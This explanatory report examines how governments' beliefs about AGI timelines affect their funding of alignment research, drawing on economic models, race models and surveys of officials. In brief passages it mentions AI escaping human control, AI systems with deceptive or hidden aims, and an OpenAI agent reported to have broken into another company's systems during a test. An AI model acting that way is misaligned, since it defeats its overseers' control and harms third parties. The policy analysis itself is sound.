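# How governments' beliefs about AI timelines shape their investment in alignment research

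## What counts as a government's belief about AI timelines, and what counts as alignment funding?

AI timelines are beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. A government that expects AGI soon has an obvious reason to fund this research now, but it also has less obvious reasons not to.

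The United Kingdom, the United States, China, France and Japan make a useful comparison because their officials have different expectations about AI timelines and their budgets fund different kinds of work. But neither beliefs nor alignment funding is easy to measure. Officials seldom name a year for AGI, and when they do, they often mean different things by the term. A budget heading such as "AI safety" can cover model testing, network security, ethics training or, occasionally, alignment.

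### What the dates refer to

A timeline is most informative when it gives probabilities for several dates. For example, an official might think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2036. In late 2026, that official could truthfully tell one audience that AGI could be two years away and another that there is an even chance it will take more than a decade.

Estimates of when AGI will arrive also depend on how it is defined. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, requires this only for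 most economically valuable work. Because AI abilities are uneven, AI could meet the second definition years before the first. More evidence about a model will not necessarily settle whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's claim to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, in which the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as AGI.

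The bar is higher for superintelligence, which means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever its design. The term goes back to *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), in which Holden Karnofsky wanted a category that did not depend on AI resembling a human mind. Official usage can be much looser. The Alignment Project, a British-led research fund, uses "transformative AI" on its website for any future model more powerful than today's, which the next major release would probably be.

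Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing more capable successors, with less and less human involvement. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that studies and tests advanced AI, reserves the term for the stage at which no person needs to intervene. Its *Technical primer* of November 2026 calls everything short of that "AI R&D automation", and describes company AI agents already writing code and running experiments while people set the priorities. So one official may say that recursive self-improvement has begun and another that it has not, even when both are describing the same laboratory.

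Loss of control is an outcome, not a level of ability. It means that AI operates outside human direction and nobody has a clear way to regain control. AI could do serious harm before AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in cyberattack, biology or persuasion may come first, however AGI is defined.

Two officials can agree about how AI will develop and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose one works in a science ministry and the other in a finance ministry, and both believe the same briefing. It predicts that by 2030 a laboratory will have a system that does most office work as well as people do. It also predicts that firms and agencies will then take years to adapt, and that the effect on jobs will show up in national statistics around 2045. When a journalist asks when AGI is coming, the science official says 2030 because he takes the question to be about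 when the system will exist, while the finance official says 2045 because he takes it to be about when the system will affect employment.

Sarma and colleagues make this point about an AI researcher and an economist, using the same two years. They distinguish when a system with the ability first exists, when organisations widely use such systems, and when society measurably changes. The gaps can be long. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across the sector. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so the old pace may be a poor guide.

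Wording greatly affects forecasts, even among specialists. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data and use the same definition still reach very different conclusions. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

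### Whose belief, and where it shows

No government has a single belief about AI timelines. In a written parliamentary answer in January 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, acknowledged considerable uncertainty about AGI and said that the possibility deserved serious attention. He gave no date. In a House of Lords exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief, a member reminded the government that the head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax went further in a separate debate on the risks of AI, also on Westminster Brief, and feared that the country might have only about five years to protect itself from superintelligence. Agencies also have their own channels. Downing Street has published an AI Security Institute (2026) letter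 of 29 November to the prime minister, Andy Burnham.

Legislators can also act on their own view. The US Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2026 to create a Pentagon committee that must assess where AI is heading and report by January 31, 2027, according to the summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. The views of whoever controls the money probably matter most for a comparison with spending. That may be a finance ministry in one country and a legislature in another. A backbench speech shows little more than that an idea is in circulation.

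What officials say about timelines is their stated belief. What their plans and budgets would make sense under is their implied belief.

What officials say about AI timelines can mislead because they may tailor it to their audience. A minister has reason to call AI imminent and revolutionary when courting investors, but to suggest that change will be gradual when asked about job losses. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, and that promoters use claims that AGI is near to argue for fast investment and light regulation. It is reasonable to guess that ministers do the same, but the paper's examples are mostly company leaders.

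Implied belief is harder to fake than stated belief, but it is also easier to misread. Suppose a ministry opens a ten-year programme to train doctoral students in alignment. Such a programme has a long lag between funding and usable results, so it looks sensible if AGI is fifteen years away and rather futile if it is three years away. An observer might conclude that the ministry has long timelines, but perhaps the finance ministry fixed the spending plan years earlier, or doctoral grants were the only instrument available.

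Spending can also be insurance. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI planning with defence planning, where officials prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. On that reading, the Pentagon committee shows only that Congress thought the possibility of AGI was worth preparing for. Sarma and colleagues add that two decision-makers with the same forecast may choose differently because their values, constraints and tolerance for risk differ.

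It is also circular to infer a government's timelines from its alignment budget and then check whether the two agree. For this comparison, implied belief has to be inferred from other evidence, such as plans for data centres, the workforce or defence.

### What alignment researchers do

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and note that these may be the intentions of developers, users or society as a whole. The work itself is quite varied. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the first grants from the Alignment Project:

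- LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system with two parts. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions will come out. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer results.
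- The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT study the rules and incentives around AI systems. One strand concerns memory: designers can make an AI system remember or deliberately forget, an option that employers of people do not have.

Alignment researchers try to change how AI systems behave or how people can steer them. Evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, without necessarily changing it. For example, finding that a model lies in one conversation out of fifty is evaluation, while finding a training method that lowers that rate is alignment research.

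Cybersecurity differs from alignment because it protects computers and networks from intruders, who could steal even a perfectly aligned model. Biosecurity protects people, animals and plants from toxins and pathogens. It overlaps with AI where a model might help someone make a weapon, but this is a problem of misuse, because the model would be doing what its user wants. Misuse and alignment are not fully separate, since training a model to refuse such a request aligns it with its developer's wishes over its user's.

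General "trustworthy AI" research covers fairness, privacy and the explanation of automated decisions, often in narrow systems like credit scoring. Much of it is worthwhile but has little to do with keeping AGI under control. However, the label can also cover alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts evaluation in a chapter on risk assessment and the building of systems in a chapter on "trustworthy, secure and reliable" ones, where much alignment work would fall. So a "trustworthy AI" programme may contain alignment research or none at all, and the only way to find out is to read its project descriptions.

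### Two ways of counting, and what to subtract

The narrow count of alignment funding covers public money whose stated purpose is alignment research. The broad count adds evaluation, other research on the risks of advanced AI, and the running costs of safety institutes, which are state bodies that study and test advanced AI, whatever their official names. Cybersecurity, biosecurity and trustworthy-AI programmes are included only in the broad count, and only if they deal specifically with advanced AI.

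The narrow count understates alignment funding because it misses alignment researchers on a safety institute's own payroll when the institute does not publish their cost separately. The AI Security Institute, for instance, has its own alignment team. The broad count overstates alignment funding because it includes a good deal of testing that does not by itself make any model safer.

Published figures need several corrections before they fit either count. Governments and companies often quote totals over several years. For example, Bengio and colleagues mention pledges of $500 billion over four years for Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, which averages $125 billion a year. New announcements can also include money that was announced earlier. The Alignment Project began with £15 million in July 2025, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported. The £27 million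 announced in February 2026 includes that sum, so adding the two to get £42 million counts the £15 million twice.

Not all of that money is public. The UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* attributes £5.6 million of it to OpenAI. Some support comes as computing time, which donors can value at list price regardless of what it costs them. Pledged funding may also never be paid out. The same press release promised a second funding round for the summer of 2026, but The Alignment Project website now lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

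A hypothetical example shows how large the corrections can be. A minister announces a "100 million AI Safety and Security Fund", and the small print spreads the money over four years and the following budget lines.

| Line in the announcement | Millions over four years | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| University AI posts, already announced last year | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Cash from technology companies | 8 | 0 | 0 |
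| Computing time donated by companies, at list price | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Security of ministries' computer networks | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fairness and privacy in tax and hospital software | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety institute: salaries and model testing | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Research on whether advanced AI helps people make pathogens | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Grants for alignment research | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 40 |
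| Per year | 25 | 5 | 10 |

The first three lines total 40 million, but that money is either not new or not the government's own. The next two are new public money for other purposes. That leaves 40 million for the broad count, or 10 million a year. Half of that goes to alignment grants, so the narrow count is 5 million a year, a twentieth of the headline figure.

Even the 5 million is planned spending. If the ministry signs grants slowly and has paid out 6 million by the end of the second year, it has spent an average of 3 million a year on alignment research.

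## Why might expecting powerful AI soon raise or lower spending on alignment?

Expecting powerful AI soon makes alignment research more urgent, but it also leaves less time for that research to produce anything useful. A government might also conclude that it is in a race and can't slow down, or that companies or other countries will do the work anyway. Short timelines could therefore raise or lower a government's spending on alignment, and could change which research it funds.

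### Why a nearer date could raise spending

Governments give distant harms less weight than near ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss two years away counts for about 90% of its full size, and a loss 20 years away for about 37%. Politicians probably discount more steeply, since voters can only punish them while they hold office. A minister who expects AGI in 2028 may not be able to leave the problem to a successor, as one who expects it in 2045 can.

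Expecting powerful AI soon gives ministers a weaker incentive to fund alignment research than it might seem, because few voters reward a minister for preventing a disaster. A minister facing an election in two years may prefer a new institute or a testing agreement with a company to research that might prevent a failure without voters noticing.

A nearer date also leaves fewer future funders to take over the work. Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gave reasons for patience. Existential risks are risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, and Ord argued that distant ones are hard to see clearly. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safe may learn later that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the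 time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Training people, recruiting them and working out which problems matter keep more of their value when done early, so he wanted more of that first. He acknowledged that some research has to happen in sequence and so needs an early start, but he was unsure how early.

Ord's advice assumed that there were decades to spare. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that nobody knows whether there are. If AI comes late, many people will have worked on safety by then. If it comes early, only the people working now can help, so each of them makes a bigger difference. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). The value of extra work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

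- how likely the soon scenario is, relative to the later one
- how well people can aim their work today at the soon problem, relative to the later one
- how much work the later problem will receive in total, relative to the soon one

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford guessed three ratios comparing early AI with later AI. The median guesses were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable, even though early AI seemed much less likely. But guesses for the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, with the other two medians unchanged, work aimed at later AI is about twice as valuable.

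The result also reversed when Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done now attracts more work later. The later problem then deserved about 50% more than the earlier one, though he thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. Government grants probably do attract more work, since they train researchers who go on to train others. A state that expects AGI in three years can't count on much of this extra work.

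### Research that takes years may arrive too late

A small model shows how urgency and delay interact. It is an illustration built for this comparison, and its inputs are not estimates.

Suppose that powerful AI arrives at a constant yearly rate *a*, so that the average wait is 1/*a* years. A research project takes *L* years. If the project finishes before AI arrives, society gains a benefit *B* on the day of arrival. If it finishes too late, society gains nothing. With a discount rate *r*, the project's expected value today is:

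*B* × *a*/(*a* + *r*) × exp(−(*a* + *r*)*L*)

The fraction *a*/(*a* + *r*) is the share of the benefit that would survive discounting if the research took no time at all. It rises towards 1 as AI gets nearer. The exponential term is the penalty for slowness, and it shrinks the value as AI gets nearer because the project is more likely to miss the deadline. With a discount rate of 5%, the model gives these values:

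| Average wait for AI | Chance that a five-year project finishes first | Value of a five-year project | Value of a six-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 90% | 0.20*B* | 0.28*B* |
| 13 years | 68% | 0.32*B* | 0.57*B* |
| 2 years | 8% | 0.06*B* | 0.69*B* |

As the expected arrival of powerful AI gets closer, the value of the five-year project rises until the average wait is about 13 years, then falls. The value of the six-month project peaks when the average wait is a little over three years. So a government that cuts grants for slow research after its timelines shorten may be acting on its forecast, having concluded that quick projects are now a better use of the money.

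Time spent on official approval also counts towards *L*. If a ministry takes 18 months to approve a six-month project, the project takes two years in total, and its value at an average wait of two years falls from 0.69*B* to 0.30*B*.

The model gives both projects the same benefit, although five years of work may well achieve more than six months. The slow project is the better choice if its benefit is at least 1.8 times as large when the average wait is 13 years, or at least 12 times as large when it is two years. The model also treats late research as worthless, but AI may arrive gradually, and a result that comes a year late may still help. It ignores partial results, diminishing returns and what other funders do. Because the rate never changes, nobody in the model learns that AI is getting closer.

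An average also hides how uncertain people are. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI, but his 80% range runs from three to 100 years away. He puts the chance of its arrival within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord wants governments to hedge more against early arrival, but he thinks that people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects, such as doctorates and new research fields. He also expects many ministers to use the uncertainty to justify believing whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

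*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives a fuller model of how fast a philanthropist should spend a pot of money. In the model, unspent money earns a return, while spending on research or on influence over AI developers raises the chance that AGI goes well. If alignment is hard and the median date for AGI is 2030, the funder should spend about 35% of the pot each year this decade. If the median is 2050, the funder should spend about 5%. Even the prospect of a clear warning shortly before AGI, when the funder could spend heavily, raised the best rate of spending before the warning.

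These results favour urgency more than the research-lag model does, mainly because the model behind them assumes that spending starts to help straight away. Governments also have less reason to save than philanthropists do, because a ministry that underspends this year usually can't keep the money for an alignment emergency in 2035.

### How much would be worth spending?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, approached the size of the budget with a method that American agencies use for safety rules. They value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones assumes a single danger that strikes after *T* years, and spending in the meantime makes it less likely. The best level of spending satisfies:

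*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *s* is the share of GDP that society spends on reducing it. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. Jones's cautious figures are 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*. Their product is 1.8%, so the best share is a little under 2% of GDP.

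Jones's full model yields a much higher figure for optimal spending. In the baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending and the danger is ten years away. Spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The optimal amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the runs, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it.

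The date has a modest effect over the range Jones considers. The best annual share to spend is 10.2% of GDP if the danger is 20 years away, 15.8% at ten years and 16.9% at five. Total spending falls as the date gets nearer, from about two years' worth of GDP to less than one, and more of the risk remains at the end. At two years, which is outside his range, the same equation gives about 4% a year, and at one year it gives zero. So annual spending rises and then falls here too, although Jones's model has no research lag. It falls because there is too little time for money to buy much safety.

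The size of the danger matters more than timelines in deciding how much a government should spend on alignment. When the baseline risk rises from 0.5% to 2%, the best share to spend each year rises from 8.3% to 23.2%. A government that expects AGI soon but thinks it harmless has little reason to fund alignment.

Jones's least certain input is how effective the money would be, which nobody has measured. He told Gilson (2026), a writer for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend was at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. There are almost certainly too few alignment researchers to use anything close to that much. His total also covers misuse, such as engineered viruses, so it is closer to the broad count than to the narrow one.

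The general conclusion is more robust than the figures. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to future generations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that society greatly underinvests in AI safety and alignment research.

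### A race can make caution look expensive

Officials who think a rival is close to powerful AI may think every precaution helps that rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this worry. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

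A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When skill mostly decides the race (a large *µ*), teams gain little from cutting corners.

Enmity between teams raises the risk of disaster, and so does information about capabilities, which the authors found surprising. A leader that can see a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. For two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

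Adding more teams usually raises the risk. With five teams, the risk is 60% with no information and about 67% in each of the other two cases. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model to two states and added luck, so that the stronger state doesn't always win. Its result on information is more hopeful. Public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut corners, but they may also discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so.

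Real people also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. Ministers have advisers and much more at stake, so this is only suggestive of how governments would act.

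Neither race model includes a date for powerful AI, so a short timeline makes a race more dangerous only if it also makes officials think that a rival is close behind or that losing would be worse. The models also assume that safety measures slow development. Delaying a release does, but a grant to a university mathematician doesn't obviously slow any company down. The race argument is therefore much stronger against delays than against research grants. It applies to grants mainly where alignment projects compete with AI developers for people and computing power.

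But a government with short timelines might decide that slowing AI development matters more than funding alignment research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common limit on capability research would extend it to 69 months. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, as a scenario rather than a forecast. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower that chance to about 54%, while the common limit would lower it to about 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

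Racing may not serve a state's own interests. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that description. If a disaster would also hit the winner, a side may do best by being cautious when its rival is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and examines when both would gain from a moratorium. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence may make a moratorium more attractive, because a frontrunner that is sure of winning has more reason to race.

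Even safety work can speed up a race. A verified warning about a dangerous AI model shows rivals that the danger is real, but it is also evidence that the sender is ahead. In Ding's model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), this sometimes leads a rival laboratory to make its next investment sooner. Ding still finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, provided that the sender's only reward is a lower chance of a shared accident. A state that publishes its own evaluations may face a similar trade-off.

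### Someone else might do the work

A finance ministry may ask why taxpayers should fund alignment when AI companies are rich and need their products to behave well. One reason is that, in Gan's race model, each company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates and ignores harm to people outside the industry. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

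Governments would also find it hard to check what companies do. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence, over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Outsiders can measure computing power, but they have more trouble telling safety research from capability research.

If AI systems will soon do alignment research better and more cheaply than people, a five-year grant to human researchers looks wasteful. Ord made a milder version of this point in 2014, when he noted that later tools could make the same research easier. But the AI researchers may themselves be misaligned, and somebody has to trust their results. A government that plans to rely on them therefore still has a reason to fund, in advance, ways to check their work. Gan's model of safety research also supports starting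 early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later and stronger system. Diverting extra computing power from customers to safety early cuts the risk in the scenario from 75% to 51%.

Each government would also like another country to pay for alignment research, because anyone can use a method once researchers publish it. Suppose a result costs 1 billion to produce and is worth 300 million to each of five countries. Together they gain 1.5 billion, but none of them would fund it alone. Firms sometimes wait for others too. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may delay its own AI product to learn from its rivals' experiments.

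Jones's equation suggests that this pull can be very strong for smaller countries. Suppose that his baseline describes American spending, and that another country has the same income per head and faces the same risk. If that country's economy is less than about a quarter the size of America's, its best selfish choice is to spend nothing, even if no other country spends anything. The economies of the United Kingdom, France and Japan are all below that size. A few unusually good grants could still be worth funding if small amounts of money are more effective than Jones assumes.

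Short timelines make it riskier for a country to free-ride on others' alignment research, because there is less time to find out whether they have funded any. Free-riding also works only if countries share their results, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy. Even when results are published, a country needs some experts of its own to understand and adapt them.

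### What each argument predicts

These arguments make different predictions about how much governments spend and what they spend it on.

| Main reasoning | Level of spending | Mix of spending |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is urgent | Alignment spending rises as expected dates get nearer | No particular change |
| Slow research may miss the deadline | Spending on slow research rises and then falls as dates get nearer | Short projects and evaluation replace doctoral training and basic theory |
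| The date is too uncertain to bet on | Spending changes little when the central forecast moves | Quick and slow projects continue side by side |
| A rival may win | Alignment's share of the AI budget falls, even if the amount rises | Money goes to work that doesn't delay development |
| Companies or AI systems will do it | The narrow count stays low | Money goes to checking companies' models and AI-written research |
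| Other countries will do it | Spending depends more on the size of the economy than on timelines | Smaller states pay for expertise to use foreign results |

Low spending alone is weak evidence of a government's reasons, because it fits several rows of the table and also fits a government that doesn't expect powerful AI. How a government divides its spending is more informative. If a state expects AGI within a few years and has replaced doctoral grants with six-month projects, it is probably worried about the deadline. If it has put the same money into data centres and military AI, the race is a more likely explanation. The timing of budget decisions is also useful evidence, because a change in officials' beliefs can only explain a budget that they set afterwards.

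## What do surveys show that officials expect?

The most detailed survey of officials' AI timelines comes from the United States, where national security practitioners expected AGI around 2032. They saw a substantial chance of losing control of AI, but were split on whether to put safety ahead of speed. Surveys of other officials have mostly covered regulation and the effects of AI, rather than when AGI will arrive. None of these surveys has shown whether officials who expect AGI sooner want to spend more on alignment research.

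### National security practitioners expect AGI around 2032

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 people for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They collected answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing more than 70 questions. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest online.

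Of the respondents, 87% worked or had previously worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of this group had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress.

The survey defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. This is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and stricter than RAND's. An "ASI-like" system, or superintelligence, would significantly surpass people in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each.

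The median survey respondent saw an even chance of AGI by 2032, according to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey. Sixty-three percent of respondents put an even chance at 2032 or earlier, and 80% put it at 2035 or earlier. The median date for a 90% chance was 2040.

The median date for superintelligence was 2038, and the median gap between AGI and superintelligence was five years. Twenty respondents thought the transition from AGI to superintelligence would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 81% expected it within ten years of AGI, but it isn't clear whether those twenty were counted in the total. If they weren't, the share of all respondents is about two-thirds.

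Nineteen of the 111 respondents gave dates in an impossible order, such as a 90% date earlier than their 50% date. The analysts corrected two sets of dates that were simply reversed and kept only the middle date from the other 17. The central estimates are therefore more trustworthy than the ranges around them.

The survey probably makes the national security community's timelines look shorter than they are. People who think AI is overrated are less likely to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it, and 85% of respondents already worked on AI risks or opportunities. Respondents also thought their colleagues were underestimating the pace of progress. One wrote of the wider community, "They think they have time to act, react, and plan." If so, a random sample would have given later dates.

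The published figures also don't show how many respondents have any influence over spending, and they combine serving and former officials. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the survey, as saying that many were still in government. A third of those with government experience had worked in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House budget office, but the figures don't count budget officials separately.

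### How likely they think it is that AI will escape control

When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, the median answer was 33%. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%, but 87% put the probability at 10% or higher.

The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would escape human control, so at least half gave it no more than a one-in-three chance. The institute has sometimes made this result sound more alarming than it is. Its press release confuses the median probability with a share of people, reporting that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen.

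Respondents may also have had different events in mind. An AI agent that briefly escapes a test environment is outside human control in one sense, but its developers can still shut it down. According to the press release, the question was about AI that people cannot bring back under control, but the full report omits that condition. If many respondents had the milder event in mind, that would help explain why they thought catastrophe was much less likely than loss of control. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

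The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, so respondents might give higher probabilities now.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. About a third of respondents said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too unsure to give a limit. Of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both their limit and the risk they expected, 34 (61%) put the risk of catastrophe at or above their limit. This is the survey's most prominent finding, but those 34 people are less than a third of the full sample, and nine of them chose the same range for both answers.

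### They want more testing, but are split on speed

On the balance between speed and safety in AI development, respondents were close to evenly divided:

| Preferred balance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this difference of three percentage points, or three or four people, as a slight tilt towards caution. But respondents who favoured safety held stronger views, and only 10% of the whole sample wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, as most companies imagine AGI would be.

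Respondents agreed more about testing. 74% gave model testing and evaluation a four or five out of five for how well it would reduce catastrophic risks. (A summary elsewhere in the document gives 79%, possibly because it leaves out people who were unsure.) Technical safeguards ranked second and international coordination last, although 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons.

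In their written answers, respondents complained that the government can't test AI systems for itself. They blamed years of underinvestment and a lack of technical staff, which leave officials dependent on what companies tell them. Several wanted the government to fund more research into the limitations and fragility of AI in security work. This was the closest any of them came to asking for alignment funding, though much of that research would be evaluation.

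The survey did include a question about funding, but alignment wasn't an option. Respondents divided 100 points among six combinations of AI with another technology, such as biotechnology, quantum technology or robotics. The combination with software and cybersecurity got 22 points on average, and the other five got close to equal shares.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that supported the survey, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Its support may have affected which questions the survey asked and who agreed to take part. The policy questions also came at the end, after long sections on threats and warfare, which could have made respondents more cautious. But hand-picked campaigners would be unlikely to split so evenly on speed and safety. The recommendations that Mauro reported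 from the institute's Hamza Chaudhry in response to the findings covered cyber defence for small organisations, talks with China and the use of existing executive powers, but not alignment research.

### Other surveys ask about effects and rules

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) provides an earlier baseline with better sampling. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys American officials, drew random samples of elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and 504 from a new sample in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, paid for the data collection.

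Hatz and colleagues asked what effects AI would have between 2025 and 2050, but not when AGI would arrive. Across both survey years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% expected more misinformation and 62% expected more innovation. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year. The rise was largest among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. On a separate question about AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35% to 55%.

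These officials know much less about AI than the national security sample does. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Local officials also don't fund alignment research. The survey is more useful as evidence of how quickly politicians' views can change after a visible advance in AI.

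Surveys of national and state politicians have been narrower. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that YouGov questioned a representative sample of 108 British MPs online in May 2023. Of these, 44% felt optimistic about AI and 23% felt they understood its implications for society. Thom Carter of the technology news site DIGIT reports that 6% of the MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI. The published summary lists no question about AGI dates, and Britain has since elected a new House of Commons.

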